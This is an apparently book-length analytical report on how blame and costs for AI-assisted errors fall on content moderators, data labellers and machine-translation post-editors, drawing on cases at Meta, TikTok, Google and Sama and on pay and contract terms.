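Meta publishes one error figure as a share of all posts and another as a share of its enforcement actions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of enforcement that was correct, at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. The two figures are compatible. If people post a million items and Meta removes 5,000 of them, 450 wrongly, then it has wrongly removed 0.045 per cent of all posts and 9 per cent of the posts it took down, and the second figure is the one that matters to people whose posts were removed.

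If that 9 per cent also applied to the EU removals of early 2025, about 2.1 million of them were wrong. If software and people erred equally often, software made 1.7 million of those mistakes with no reviewer involved, so no reviewer's score fell. Late in 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrong removals. Users lost their posts, at least temporarily. Meta mentioned the bug in one sentence of its own report, and no other consequence for the company is known.

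Reviewers have also helped measure how many harmful posts stay up. Meta estimates how much banned material users see by labelling samples of content. At the end of 2025, the share of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise, which Meta attributed partly to better training for reviewers. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure how much its moderation software misses.

The pandemic gave a rough idea of what reviewers had been catching. In spring 2020, YouTube sent many of them home and let its software remove more videos without a human check. Removals nearly doubled from one quarter to the next, to more than 11 million, and the number of videos reinstated on appeal rose from about 41,000 to about 160,000. YouTube had deliberately chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and AI was far weaker in 2020 than it is today. The creators of the reinstated videos bore the consequences of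 that choice until someone read their appeals.

Users in the EU can also take disputes with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms to an outside body, Appeals Centre Europe. It received nearly 10,000 complaints in its first months and found about 3,300 within its remit, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. More than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. People with a good case are more likely to complain, and platforms lost some of the disputes by default, so this share isn't the platforms' overall error rate.

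### Kenosha

On 25 August 2020, during protests over a police shooting in Kenosha, Wisconsin, 17-year-old Kyle Rittenhouse shot three men, killing two. A jury later acquitted him. A militia called the Kenosha Guard had used a Facebook page and event to call armed people onto the streets. Users flagged the event at least 455 times, according to an internal Facebook report obtained by BuzzFeed and cited in SowetanLIVE's *Zuckerberg says Facebook's failure to remove militia page an 'operational mistake'* (2020). BuzzFeed also reported that four moderators had reviewed the event and found no violation.

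Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called this an "operational mistake" in a video three days after the shooting. The contractors and reviewers who first received the complaints "basically didn't pick this up", he said, and the team responsible for dangerous organisations recognised the violation when it looked again. Fortune (2020) noted that the rule against such militias was only a couple of weeks old. Zuckerberg also said Facebook had found no evidence that Rittenhouse followed the page.

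A chief executive publicly attributed a failure to some of the lowest-paid people in the pipeline, which is close to what Doctorow describes. But Zuckerberg's own account suggests that the routing of complaints was at fault. Facebook had a team that could recognise the violation, yet it sent hundreds of complaints to people outside that team, who were applying a new rule. The 455 reports on one event could have triggered an automatic transfer to the specialists. The moderators might have caught this event, but a better routing design could have caught all such events. Under Davies's rule, most of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the routing.

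It is not public whether the vendor marked down or dismissed the four moderators. Nobody named them, so they escaped the personal exposure that Rafaela Vasquez suffered after the Uber crash. The explanation did little to help Facebook. Coverage stayed on the company, which had to apologise a few days later for claiming credit for removing the event when the organisers had deleted it themselves.

### Barcelona

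Telus, a Canadian vendor, had moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Barcelona since 2018, in languages from Catalan to Hebrew. In April 2025 it sent home as many as 2,000 people after Meta severed the contract, Landauro reported for Reuters in *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. Telus eventually laid off 2,062. The main unions agreed to a redundancy package, but a smaller union, FIST, sued both Telus and Meta, and the Catalan High Court heard the case on 15 September 2026.

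FIST called the layoffs retaliation. According to Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026), the union told the court that the staff had more than 1,200 claims pending when they lost their jobs. Some were about psychological harm and others about pay, because moderators working in southern European languages earned less than those working in northern ones. FIST says the work then moved to Austria, Germany and Slovakia. It wants the court to annul the dismissals and reinstate the staff, which it estimates could cost the companies more than €90 million.

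Meta and Telus replied that the layoffs resulted from the end of the contract and had an economic cause. Meta's lawyer described its relationship with the Telus subsidiary as "purely commercial", according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In the press accounts of the hearing, neither side said that the moderators had been making too many mistakes. The companies attribute the loss of 2,062 jobs to a business decision and FIST attributes it to the workers' complaints, but neither account makes the layoffs a sanction for an AI error. The same goes for the dismissals that Kenyan moderators are challenging in a separate suit, in which a court postponed a ruling in February 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

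At the end of a hearing about 2,062 jobs, the Catalan court still didn't have a full copy of Meta's contract with the vendor. In November it paused its ruling and asked Meta for a complete, translated copy, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026), which cites the newspaper elDiario.es. The contract might show how much say Meta had over the Barcelona staff.

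About 700 other former Barcelona moderators allege psychological harm in a broader collective suit for compensation, and a law firm is preparing claims against Meta and Telus for the family of one who died by suicide in October 2026. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) describes recruits who were told they would track fake news and then spent years looking at the worst material on the platforms.

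Many such cases have targeted the vendor rather than the platform. TikTok's former moderators in Barcelona are suing Majorel, which the French outsourcing group TP has owned since 2023. One of them, a young Belgian woman, said in La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026) that she was still taking antidepressants two years after her dismissal. Outsourcing may well distance a platform from a harm in this case, as Equidem's writer argued, but the harm isn't a penalty for an error.

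### TikTok, and Meta's plan to need fewer people

TikTok employs many of its moderators directly and has been cutting their jobs. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, counts 300 jobs cut in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London during 2025. On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut another 667 in Ireland, 40 per cent of its staff there. The London moderators were about to vote on union recognition when TikTok announced their layoffs. Some have since brought a legal claim alleging union-busting, which TikTok rejects.

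TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from whatever the software misses. The 97 per cent figure measures the software's share of removals, which would stay high even if the software were removing harmless videos or missing terrible ones, so it can't settle whether human moderators are still needed.

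The Irish cuts also affect people with more influence than moderators. In an open letter, the union Data-CWU listed staff who write the rules, language experts who understand local context, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism. These people could notice when a classifier keeps making the same mistake and change the rule. None of them appears to have lost a job over an error, but the cuts will leave fewer of them to answer for future errors.

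In March 2026, Meta (2026) also announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on advanced AI over the next few years. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much banned adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) noted that Accenture is among the vendors that have supplied Meta's moderators. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its next report.

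These cuts weigh against Doctorow's claim that reviewers are there to take the blame. A company that valued its moderators mainly as scapegoats would be slower to cut them. Meta does plan to keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. It could be keeping them to take the blame, since these decisions are the most likely to end in court, or only to get the decisions right.

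### When the platforms paid

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States who had worked for its vendors. Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, had sued in 2018, saying the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, or around $4,600 each before lawyers' fees. Each was to get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosed condition could claim far more. Facebook also agreed to have its vendors offer more counselling, but admitted no wrongdoing. In 2019 Cognizant had announced it would leave content moderation, after Newton's reporting on its sites.

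The settlement is good evidence that a vendor doesn't always shield the organisation that hires it, because Facebook paid people it had never employed. But it paid them for the harm the images caused, regardless of how accurately they had judged those images. In terms of the earlier model, the payment did not raise s, the share of the loss from a wrong decision that the organisation bears.

Regulators are more likely to make companies bear the consequences, but several of the best-known fines were for something other than bad moderation decisions. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for leaving complaints out of a transparency report. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Some of the largest fines for leaving particular posts up came from a Moscow court. In December 2021 it ordered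 Google to pay 7.2 billion roubles (about $98 million) and Meta about 2 billion for repeatedly failing to delete content banned in Russia, which could mean refusing to censor it.

The European Commission has lately preferred to change how platforms work. Its October 2025 finding against Meta covered the reporting of illegal posts as well as appeals, and The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) gave child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples of what users could not easily flag. The case ended without a fine on 30 November 2026, after Meta promised simpler reporting and complaints. The EU's tech chief said people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to flag a post, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The Commission has also accused TikTok of failing to protect children. In November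 it told the company to change its recommendation feed, which is separate from moderators' decisions, because of a "rabbit hole effect", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported.

Three days after accepting Meta's promises, the Commission made a preliminary finding that does concern reviewers. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, with billions of views in the EU. Meta had reported removing more than 159 million scam adverts worldwide in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone complained. The Commission still thinks Meta failed to learn from the risk, which stayed largely unchanged across its first four annual risk assessments. It suggests remedies including "adequate training and resources to human reviewers".

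Zuckerberg said reviewers had missed something in the Kenosha case, whereas here the Commission treats it as Meta's job to give reviewers a chance to spot scams. Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not imposed a fine. Any fine would be capped at 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or around $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. It would penalise a pattern across millions of adverts, while a single wrong decision would still cost a platform very little.

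### Who bore what

| Case | Moderators | Vendor | Platform | Penalised for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scores in Phoenix, 2019 | Low scores, risk of dismissal | Bad press; Cognizant left the business | Bad press | Yes |
| Kenosha, 2020 | Public blame as a group | No known penalty | Criticism, an apology | Blamed, but no known individual penalty |
| US settlement, 2020 | Psychological harm; at least $1,000 each | Had to offer more counselling | $52 million | No, the claim was for injury |
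| Barcelona, 2025–26 | 2,062 jobs | Lost the contract; defendant | Defendant, no ruling yet | No, the contract ended; FIST alleges retaliation |
| TikTok, 2025–26 | Hundreds of jobs in several countries | Few direct effects, as TikTok employed these staff | Legal claim in London | No, TikTok was cutting staff as it automated |
| Scam adverts, 2026 | No known penalty | No known penalty | Preliminary finding, possible fine | No |

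The only clear "yes" in the table rests on what moderators told a journalist in 2019, and the Kenyan testimony about bonuses is similar evidence. Vendors impose these penalties internally on one worker at a time, which leaves much less of a trace than a mass layoff or a court case. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many moderators their vendors dismissed for low scores. Former moderators could give a first estimate if they recovered enough employment files showing both audit scores and reasons for dismissal.

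## Data labelling: who bore the consequences

People may notice when a moderator wrongly leaves a post up or takes one down, but a labeller's mistake goes into a training set with many thousands of other labels. If the finished model later makes errors, its developer can seldom trace them to one person's work. Clients and vendors therefore check labels as they arrive and penalise workers whose labels fail, often months before the public uses the AI. Labellers can lose pay or their accounts before any AI error has happened, so it matters a great deal whether the check is accurate.

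### How clients and vendors check labels

The client first writes instructions that list the permitted categories, give examples and set rules for awkward cases. A team labelling street scenes for a self-driving car might have to draw a box around every pedestrian but ignore people on posters. New workers usually take a short test. On many projects, software then proposes each label and the worker corrects it, so the worker reviews a machine's output much as a moderator does.

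Clients also mix in hidden test items, called gold questions, whose answers they have already settled, and a worker who gets too many wrong loses access to the task. This is a good way to catch people who click at random. Someone guessing among four options has about one chance in 285 of getting at least seven out of ten right, while a careful worker who is right 90 per cent of the time passes about 99 times in 100. But if the client got two of the ten answers wrong, the careful worker fails about 18 per cent of the time, and the client's mistakes are recorded as the worker's.

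Gold questions cost money because somebody has to decide the correct answer to each one first. A cheaper method is to give the same item to several workers and score each worker by how often they match the majority.

On crowdwork platforms, a low score can quickly reduce a worker's income. In *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman explained that a client on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could reject finished work, pay nothing for it and keep the rights to it. Rejections also lowered the worker's approval rate, which other clients used to decide who could take their tasks, so one client's bad judgement could limit the work available to that person elsewhere on the platform. Irani and Silberman built a website where workers could rate clients in return. Labellers in Kenya have also organised. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports on the Data Labelers Association's fight against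 low pay.

The last step is closing the labeller's account, as Remotasks did to its Kenyan labellers in 2024. The labellers and the company give different reasons for the closures.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose five workers each label the same 100 posts from Nairobi as "threat" or "harmless". To pass, a worker must agree with the majority on 95 per cent of the posts. All five get the 90 easy posts right. The other ten contain a threat in Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili and English. Four workers don't know the phrase and choose "harmless". The fifth grew up with it and chooses "threat", so that worker agrees with the majority on only 90 per cent of the posts and fails.

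| Worker | Labels that match the majority | Labels that are correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who miss the slang | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | Pass |
| The one who knows it | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Fail |

If the client pays three cents for each accepted label, the four workers who marked the ten threats as harmless earn $3.00 each. The fifth, who recognised the threats, earns $2.70 and may lose the account. The training set now contains the ten wrong labels. If the model later misses threats in Sheng and someone looks into the cause, they will find the only worker who understood the messages recorded as unreliable.

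Adding workers doesn't always make the majority answer more accurate. If each worker has a 70 per cent chance of being right on a two-way question, and they err independently, the majority of five is right 84 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, worse than one worker alone. Majority scoring is therefore least reliable on items where few workers have the necessary knowledge.

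A more refined method, from Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates each worker's error rate and gives the better workers' votes more weight. But when there is no answer key, it estimates those error rates from how often the workers agree with one another, so in this example it would give the fifth worker's vote the least weight.

The vendor could instead send the ten disputed posts to someone who knows the slang before scoring any labellers. This would add ten decisions to the 500 labels it has already bought. For other questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, there may be no right answer. Aroyo and Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement between labellers is often a sign that an item is ambiguous, and that clients lose information when they treat disagreement as bad work.

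### Annotator bias and the client's categories

Researchers use the term "annotator bias" for systematic errors that come from labellers' backgrounds or opinions. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist who studies data work, thinks researchers who use the term often blame the wrong people.

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They found that the interests and priorities of people further up the chain largely determined how labellers interpreted an image. Clients imposed the categories, and most people at the companies took this for granted. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. They concluded that the instructions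 carried the clients' view of the world into the data, and that workers obeyed them because they badly needed the income.

Suppose a client wants photographs of faces sorted into five racial groups. A labeller who thinks a face fits none of them still has to pick one. Auditors may well find later that labellers from different countries picked differently, and may call this annotator bias, even though no labeller could have added a sixth category or refused to guess. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Miceli, Posada and Yang argue that researchers who look only for bias miss the working conditions and commercial pressures that shape a dataset.

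Labellers do make mistakes, and somebody has to catch them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong in ten test sets commonly used to measure AI models, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a famous collection of photographs. Some workers also cut corners. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of them had used a language model. A client that paid for human judgement and received a language model's output would have a fair complaint, and so would the workers who did the job honestly and lost time by it.

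Some of ImageNet's errors come from its design. Its makers asked workers whether a picture contained one particular object, so a photograph of a cluttered desk could end up with an odd label that no worker had chosen.

The most useful evidence supports both sides. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that in several widely used datasets, labellers tended to rate tweets with markers of African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those datasets were then up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. The bias began in the labellers' judgements, but when the researchers told labellers that a tweet was probably in that dialect, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A client could have made that change to the instructions in a day, while the labellers had no power to make it, so under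 Davies's rule the client bears much of the responsibility.

The study also shows a limit to comparing a worker with colleagues who had the same item and the same time, a test that otherwise works well. The comparison identifies a careless worker only if the colleagues don't share a blind spot. When they do, an error looks like the correct answer, and only a check by someone outside the group can find it.

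### Google's raters

The raters who grade Google's chatbot answers through GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi, also face pressure to agree. According to the Guardian investigation, two raters whose scores differed had to hold a "consensus meeting" and settle on an answer. One rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing scores. Antonio Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation could sway such decisions. As with the posts in Sheng, the rater who gives way may have been right.

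These raters are better paid than labellers in Nairobi. *The Guardian* reported starting pay of $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who have specialist knowledge. Varsha Bansal later reported in *Wired* (*Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, 2025) that super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same job.

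Raters with specialist knowledge still got tasks outside it. Besides the writer who had to deal with chemotherapy doses, one super rater told the Guardian they got questions on astrophysics and mathematics despite knowing neither subject. A Google rule from December 2024 made this more likely by stopping raters from skipping subjects they didn't know. Because of that rule and a time limit that had fallen to 15 minutes, some ratings were little more than guesses about which answer sounded better.

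In August 2025 GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, in at least two rounds and without warning, Bansal reported. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only that the project was in a "ramp-down". Two others complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. One attributed their firing to raising questions about pay, and the other to speaking up about conditions. Bansal also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to build a system that would rate answers automatically.

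Google told *Wired* that these raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions, and that it audited its suppliers against a code of conduct. This may be correct about employment law, but it omits the rule on skipping, which Google wrote and which determined whether a rater had a chance of being right.

Neither company is known to have blamed the laid-off raters for bad answers. Google would have found that difficult, because it says ratings don't directly affect its models. When its search summaries recommended glue on pizza in 2024, its head of search, Liz Reid, publicly attributed such answers mainly to unusual questions, satirical pages and jokes on forums, and did not mention raters. The case does show that raters can have very little job security, and two of them say they lost their jobs for complaining.

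### The footage from Meta's glasses

Workers' complaints about the work were also at issue in Nairobi in 2026. Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses have a camera and microphones, and wearers can ask an AI assistant about what they are looking at. On 27 February, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that staff at the vendor Sama were labelling personal images and videos from the glasses to help train Meta's AI (TechCabal, *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*, 2026). The workers had seen people undressing, having sex and using the toilet, as well as bank details. One worker said of the people in the clips, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Fortune, 2026).

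UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains that photographs and videos wearers take on purpose go to their phones, where contractors don't see them. The labellers saw the images that go with questions to Meta AI, and some wearers had activated the assistant by accident. Such accidents may be rare for any one person, but Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025.

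Meta says it filters the data to remove identifying information. If the accounts workers gave to journalists are right, the filters let some faces through. Content moderators can at least remove a post, but according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, the labellers had no way to flag footage they thought had been recorded without consent, and they could have lost their jobs for refusing to label it. Non-disclosure agreements also discouraged them from talking about what they saw.

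IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors* reports that Meta paused its work with Sama and later ended the contract. On 16 April, less than seven weeks after the Swedish reports, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. The Next Web says they had six days' notice. According to Capital FM, Sama said most of them worked on the programme Meta had cancelled. Perrigo reported that Sama began liquidating in November.

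It is uncertain how many of the 1,108 had seen footage from the glasses. ITWeb's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* describes a contract that also covered content moderation. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta but had continued labelling data for it. It also reports that former moderators are suing Meta in Kenya.

### Three explanations for the end of the contract

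Meta said it had ended the contract because Sama "don't meet our standards". It did not say which standards, or when it had judged Sama against them. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that Meta had never told it of any shortfall in performance. Sama also said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing workers for speaking out and said the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta had not responded to that allegation when The Next Web published its account.

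The timing is consistent with Wambalo's explanation, but also with others. A client might drop a vendor after a leak because it no longer trusts the vendor with private recordings, which would feel much like retaliation to the labellers. Meta had also announced in March that it wanted to rely less on outside vendors, although that announcement concerned moderation. Meta's claim about standards could also be true, if Sama's labels were simply poor.

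Vendors usually report quality scores to their clients, so Sama's scores from before 27 February would show whether Meta had grounds to complain about the labels. The notice ending the contract might identify the breached standard, and dated messages would show whether Meta had planned to leave before the story came out. If the scores had always been good and nobody at Meta had discussed leaving before then, Wambalo's case would be much stronger.

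None of this makes the redundancies a punishment for an AI error. The labellers had exposed a problem, and nobody has publicly accused any of them of mislabelling a clip. Kenya's Employment Act defines redundancy as the loss of a job "through no fault of an employee", so Sama's redundancy notices imply that the workers weren't to blame. Even if Meta did mean that the labels were poor, it would have ended 1,108 people's work regardless of how accurate each person was.

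The case is still evidence about accountability. If Meta ended the contract because of the reports, other labellers have learned that revealing a client's mistake can cost them and hundreds of colleagues their income. They may draw the same lesson even if Meta had another reason, because it hasn't given one that anybody can check. This matters for AI quality too, since workers who are afraid to report a faulty filter will probably also keep quiet about a faulty category.

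It is a poor example of an accountability sink in one important respect, because the workers' disclosure sent regulators and lawyers directly to Meta.

### Action against Meta

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office called the Swedish report "concerning" in early March and asked Meta how it handled the recordings. In Kenya, a group called The Oversight Lab petitioned the data protection commissioner on 6 March. The commissioner confirmed an investigation on 31 March and promised to publish the findings, according to The Standard.

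American consumers sued the same month, alleging that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while contractors abroad could view and label the recordings. On 31 August the plaintiffs widened the case to include bystanders who had never bought or worn the glasses (Hong, 2026, *'Feeding the beast'*). Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. It says it may review what people share with its AI to improve its products, as many other companies do. The court has not yet decided whether any of the claims are true.

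The most detailed findings come from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who took apart a first-generation pair of the glasses and published a 53-page report on 10 September, summarised in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026). The light meant to warn bystanders is often too dim to notice. On the second-generation glasses, it doesn't come on when the wearer is only asking Meta AI about the surroundings, the kind of use that produced the labellers' clips. The commissioner holds wearers responsible as well as Meta, because wearers should get bystanders' permission. But Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training its AI on these recordings, according to *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (MLex, 2026).

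If the commissioner is right, much of the footage should never have been sent to labellers, however well they did their job. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have fined Meta over the glasses.

Two weeks after the Hamburg report, Meta said it would stop training its AI on visual data from the glasses of people who opt out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). Only the wearer can opt out, not bystanders who appear in the picture.

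## Machine translation: who bore the consequences

Moderators and data labellers mostly answer to an employer or a platform. Post-editors are often freelancers selling a finished text, and their contracts can make them responsible in advance for any errors. They also see the original alongside the machine translation, so a client can always argue that they should have caught a mistake. Agencies and freelancers settle most complaints privately, so the published evidence concerns contract terms and pay more than recorded punishments.

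### What the standards ask for

ISO, the international standards body, has one standard for human translation and another for post-editing. Under ISO 17100, from 2015, translators must check their own work, and a second person must then revise it against the original. That standard excludes post-edited machine output. ISO 18587, from 2017, covers post-editing, but it sets requirements only for full post-editing and describes light post-editing in an annex. The post-editor needs much the same qualifications as a translator and must ensure that nothing is missing, added or wrong while keeping as much of the machine's text as possible. The standard does not require a second person to revise the text.

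Agencies give similar instructions. *LangMark* (2025) reproduces a set that requires linguists to compare the source with the machine's suggestion and reuse its good parts, reordering them and correcting word forms. The result must be accurate, use the approved terms and "read as if written in the target language". The linguists' corrections then went into a dataset for automatic post-editing, in which software does the same job.

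Agencies save a lot of money by leaving out the second reader. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), based on responses from 176 freelancers in Belgium in 2024, reports median agency rates from English into French of €0.09 a word for translation, €0.03 for revision and €0.05 for post-editing. At those rates, a 5,000-word text costs an agency €600 with a translator and a reviser, or €250 with one post-editor. If the post-editor misses an error, no one else has to check the text before the client sees it.

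### What an hour of careful checking earns

The agency seldom pays the full rate for every word. It keeps a translation memory, a database of sentences that people have already translated, and uses software to compare each new text with it. It pays less, or nothing, for sentences that match an old one. Agencies imposed such discounts in 80 per cent of the post-editing arrangements that Girletti and Lefer's respondents described, and some respondents had to check certain sentences for free.

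Suppose an agency needs a manual of 5,000 words, in 250 sentences, translated from English into French. Under its pay grid, which is invented but typical, the agency pays nothing for the 500 words that exactly match the translation memory, 60 per cent of the rate for the 1,000 words that partly match, and the full rate for the other 3,500. The translator is paid for the equivalent of 4,100 words, or €205 at the Belgian median rate.

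Reading and comparing a sentence in both languages takes about a minute, so the whole manual takes 4 hours 10 minutes. Queries and delivery take another half hour. With a good machine draft, perhaps 100 sentences need a one-minute correction. With a poor one, 200 sentences might need two minutes each. A post-editor could instead read only the French, which takes 28 minutes, and spend a minute on each of the 50 sentences that look wrong.

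| How the post-editor works | Time | Earnings per hour, before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Compares every sentence, good draft | 6 hours 20 minutes | €32 |
| Compares every sentence, poor draft | 11 hours 20 minutes | €18 |
| Reads only the French | 1 hour 48 minutes | €114 |

Payment by the word therefore rewards the post-editor for skipping the comparison that both the standard and the instructions require. Unless an error comes to light, the client can't tell from the finished text whether the post-editor made the comparison.

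Post-editing can pay more per hour than translating. With the same grid, translating the manual from scratch would earn €369 and, at 2,500 words a day, take two eight-hour days, which works out at €23 an hour. Because the post-editing rate is five-ninths of the translation rate, post-editing pays more per hour whenever it takes less than about 56 per cent of the time translating would. In this example, post-editing takes well under that with a good draft and longer with a poor one. Some of the Belgian freelancers complained that bad drafts came without warning or any change in the rate.

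Hourly pay would move the risk of a poor machine draft to the agency. Two respondents reported averaging €25 an hour for post-editing from English into French. At that rate, the good draft would cost the agency about €158 and the poor one about €283, so the agency would have a reason to choose a better engine. Of 81 respondents who named the best way to charge for post-editing, 59 chose charging by the hour. But they mentioned agencies paying by the source word 63 times and by the hour only nine times.

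Better engines will not remove the problem, because comparing the two texts takes 4 hours 10 minutes even when the draft is perfect. If the rate fell to €0.03 a word as drafts improved, a careful post-editor who found nothing to correct would earn about €26 an hour and would have less reason each month to keep checking for errors.

### Why freelancers accept the terms

In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) report that only 21 per cent of the 52 Belgian respondents who post-edited for agencies were satisfied with what they earned from it, the lowest figure in their survey. They note that in 2024 the European Language Industry Survey recorded an overall fall in freelancers' prices for the first time. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) covered 654 freelancers in 42 countries. Fewer than half thought their work was a viable long-term career, and 23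 per cent were considering leaving it.

In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 per cent were thinking of leaving because of AI translation tools. Many reported that their work was shifting towards post-editing, and clients' insistence on AI tools came up repeatedly. Only 18 per cent of members started the survey, and those with the most to complain about may have been more likely to respond.

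Some translators have fared better. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025) reports that just under a third of 114 members of the Belgian translators' federation saw their turnover rise in 2024. Girletti and Lefer cite another European survey from 2024 in which rates had risen or held steady for about 70 per cent of 600 respondents. Still, a freelancer with falling rates and one or two agencies as clients is in a weak position to refuse a poor draft or dispute a liability clause.

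### What post-editors miss

If a translation engine dropped the "not" from "Do not restart the pump until the valve is closed", the French translation would still be grammatical, and somebody reading only the French might well accept it. The risk is greater now that machine output reads smoothly. A marketing translator quoted in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, says that AI errors are harder to detect, especially for people who aren't language professionals.

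*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares specialised translations by three engines, DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation, with versions edited by translators and by experts in language technology. It ranks the ten most frequent types of error in each of the five sets. The types include spelling errors, which a reader can spot in the translation alone, and omissions and distortions of meaning, which a reader can usually detect only by checking the source. Some types are among the most frequent in all five sets, including the edited ones, but the ranking gives no totals, so the editors may have removed most errors of every type.

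The machine's draft also influences what post-editors write. Antonio Toral found in *Post-editese* (2019) that post-edited texts had a simpler vocabulary and stayed closer to the source language's patterns than translations from scratch. This is a form of anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. It may do little harm in a manual, and agencies invite it when they tell post-editors to keep as much of the machine's text as possible. It becomes a problem when a post-editor accepts the machine's interpretation of an ambiguous sentence without considering another.

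Masaru Yamada's study of student translators, also from 2019, suggested that they corrected a smaller share of errors in neural machine translation than in the clumsier output of older systems. Students are not professionals, and engines have improved greatly since then, so neither study shows how often experienced post-editors miss errors today. An agency could measure this by planting errors in real jobs, as Kasneci and Kasneci propose for reviewers generally.

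Agencies can also buy software that highlights the words most likely to be wrong. In several experiments, the highlighting saved post-editors little or no time, even when it was based on corrections that people had made. Post-editors who trust the highlights may also read unmarked sentences less carefully, an automation bias that affects other reviewers too.

### Who pays under the contract

An agency's contract with a freelance post-editor can include a quality warranty, in which the post-editor guarantees that the text is accurate and complete, and an indemnity, in which the post-editor agrees to cover the agency's losses if a client makes a claim. Other clauses let the agency demand free corrections, deduct part of the fee for poor quality or lateness, or require the freelancer to carry professional insurance. An agency that scores a sample of the work usually counts errors by severity,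 regardless of whether the machine or the post-editor introduced them.

The post-editor's risk depends mostly on whether the contract caps liability. If the missing "not" caused €10,000 in damage to a client's equipment, a post-editor with an uncapped indemnity could owe the whole sum, equal to the fees from about 49 jobs like the manual. A cap at the value of the job, which some translators' associations recommend in their model terms, would limit the debt to €205.

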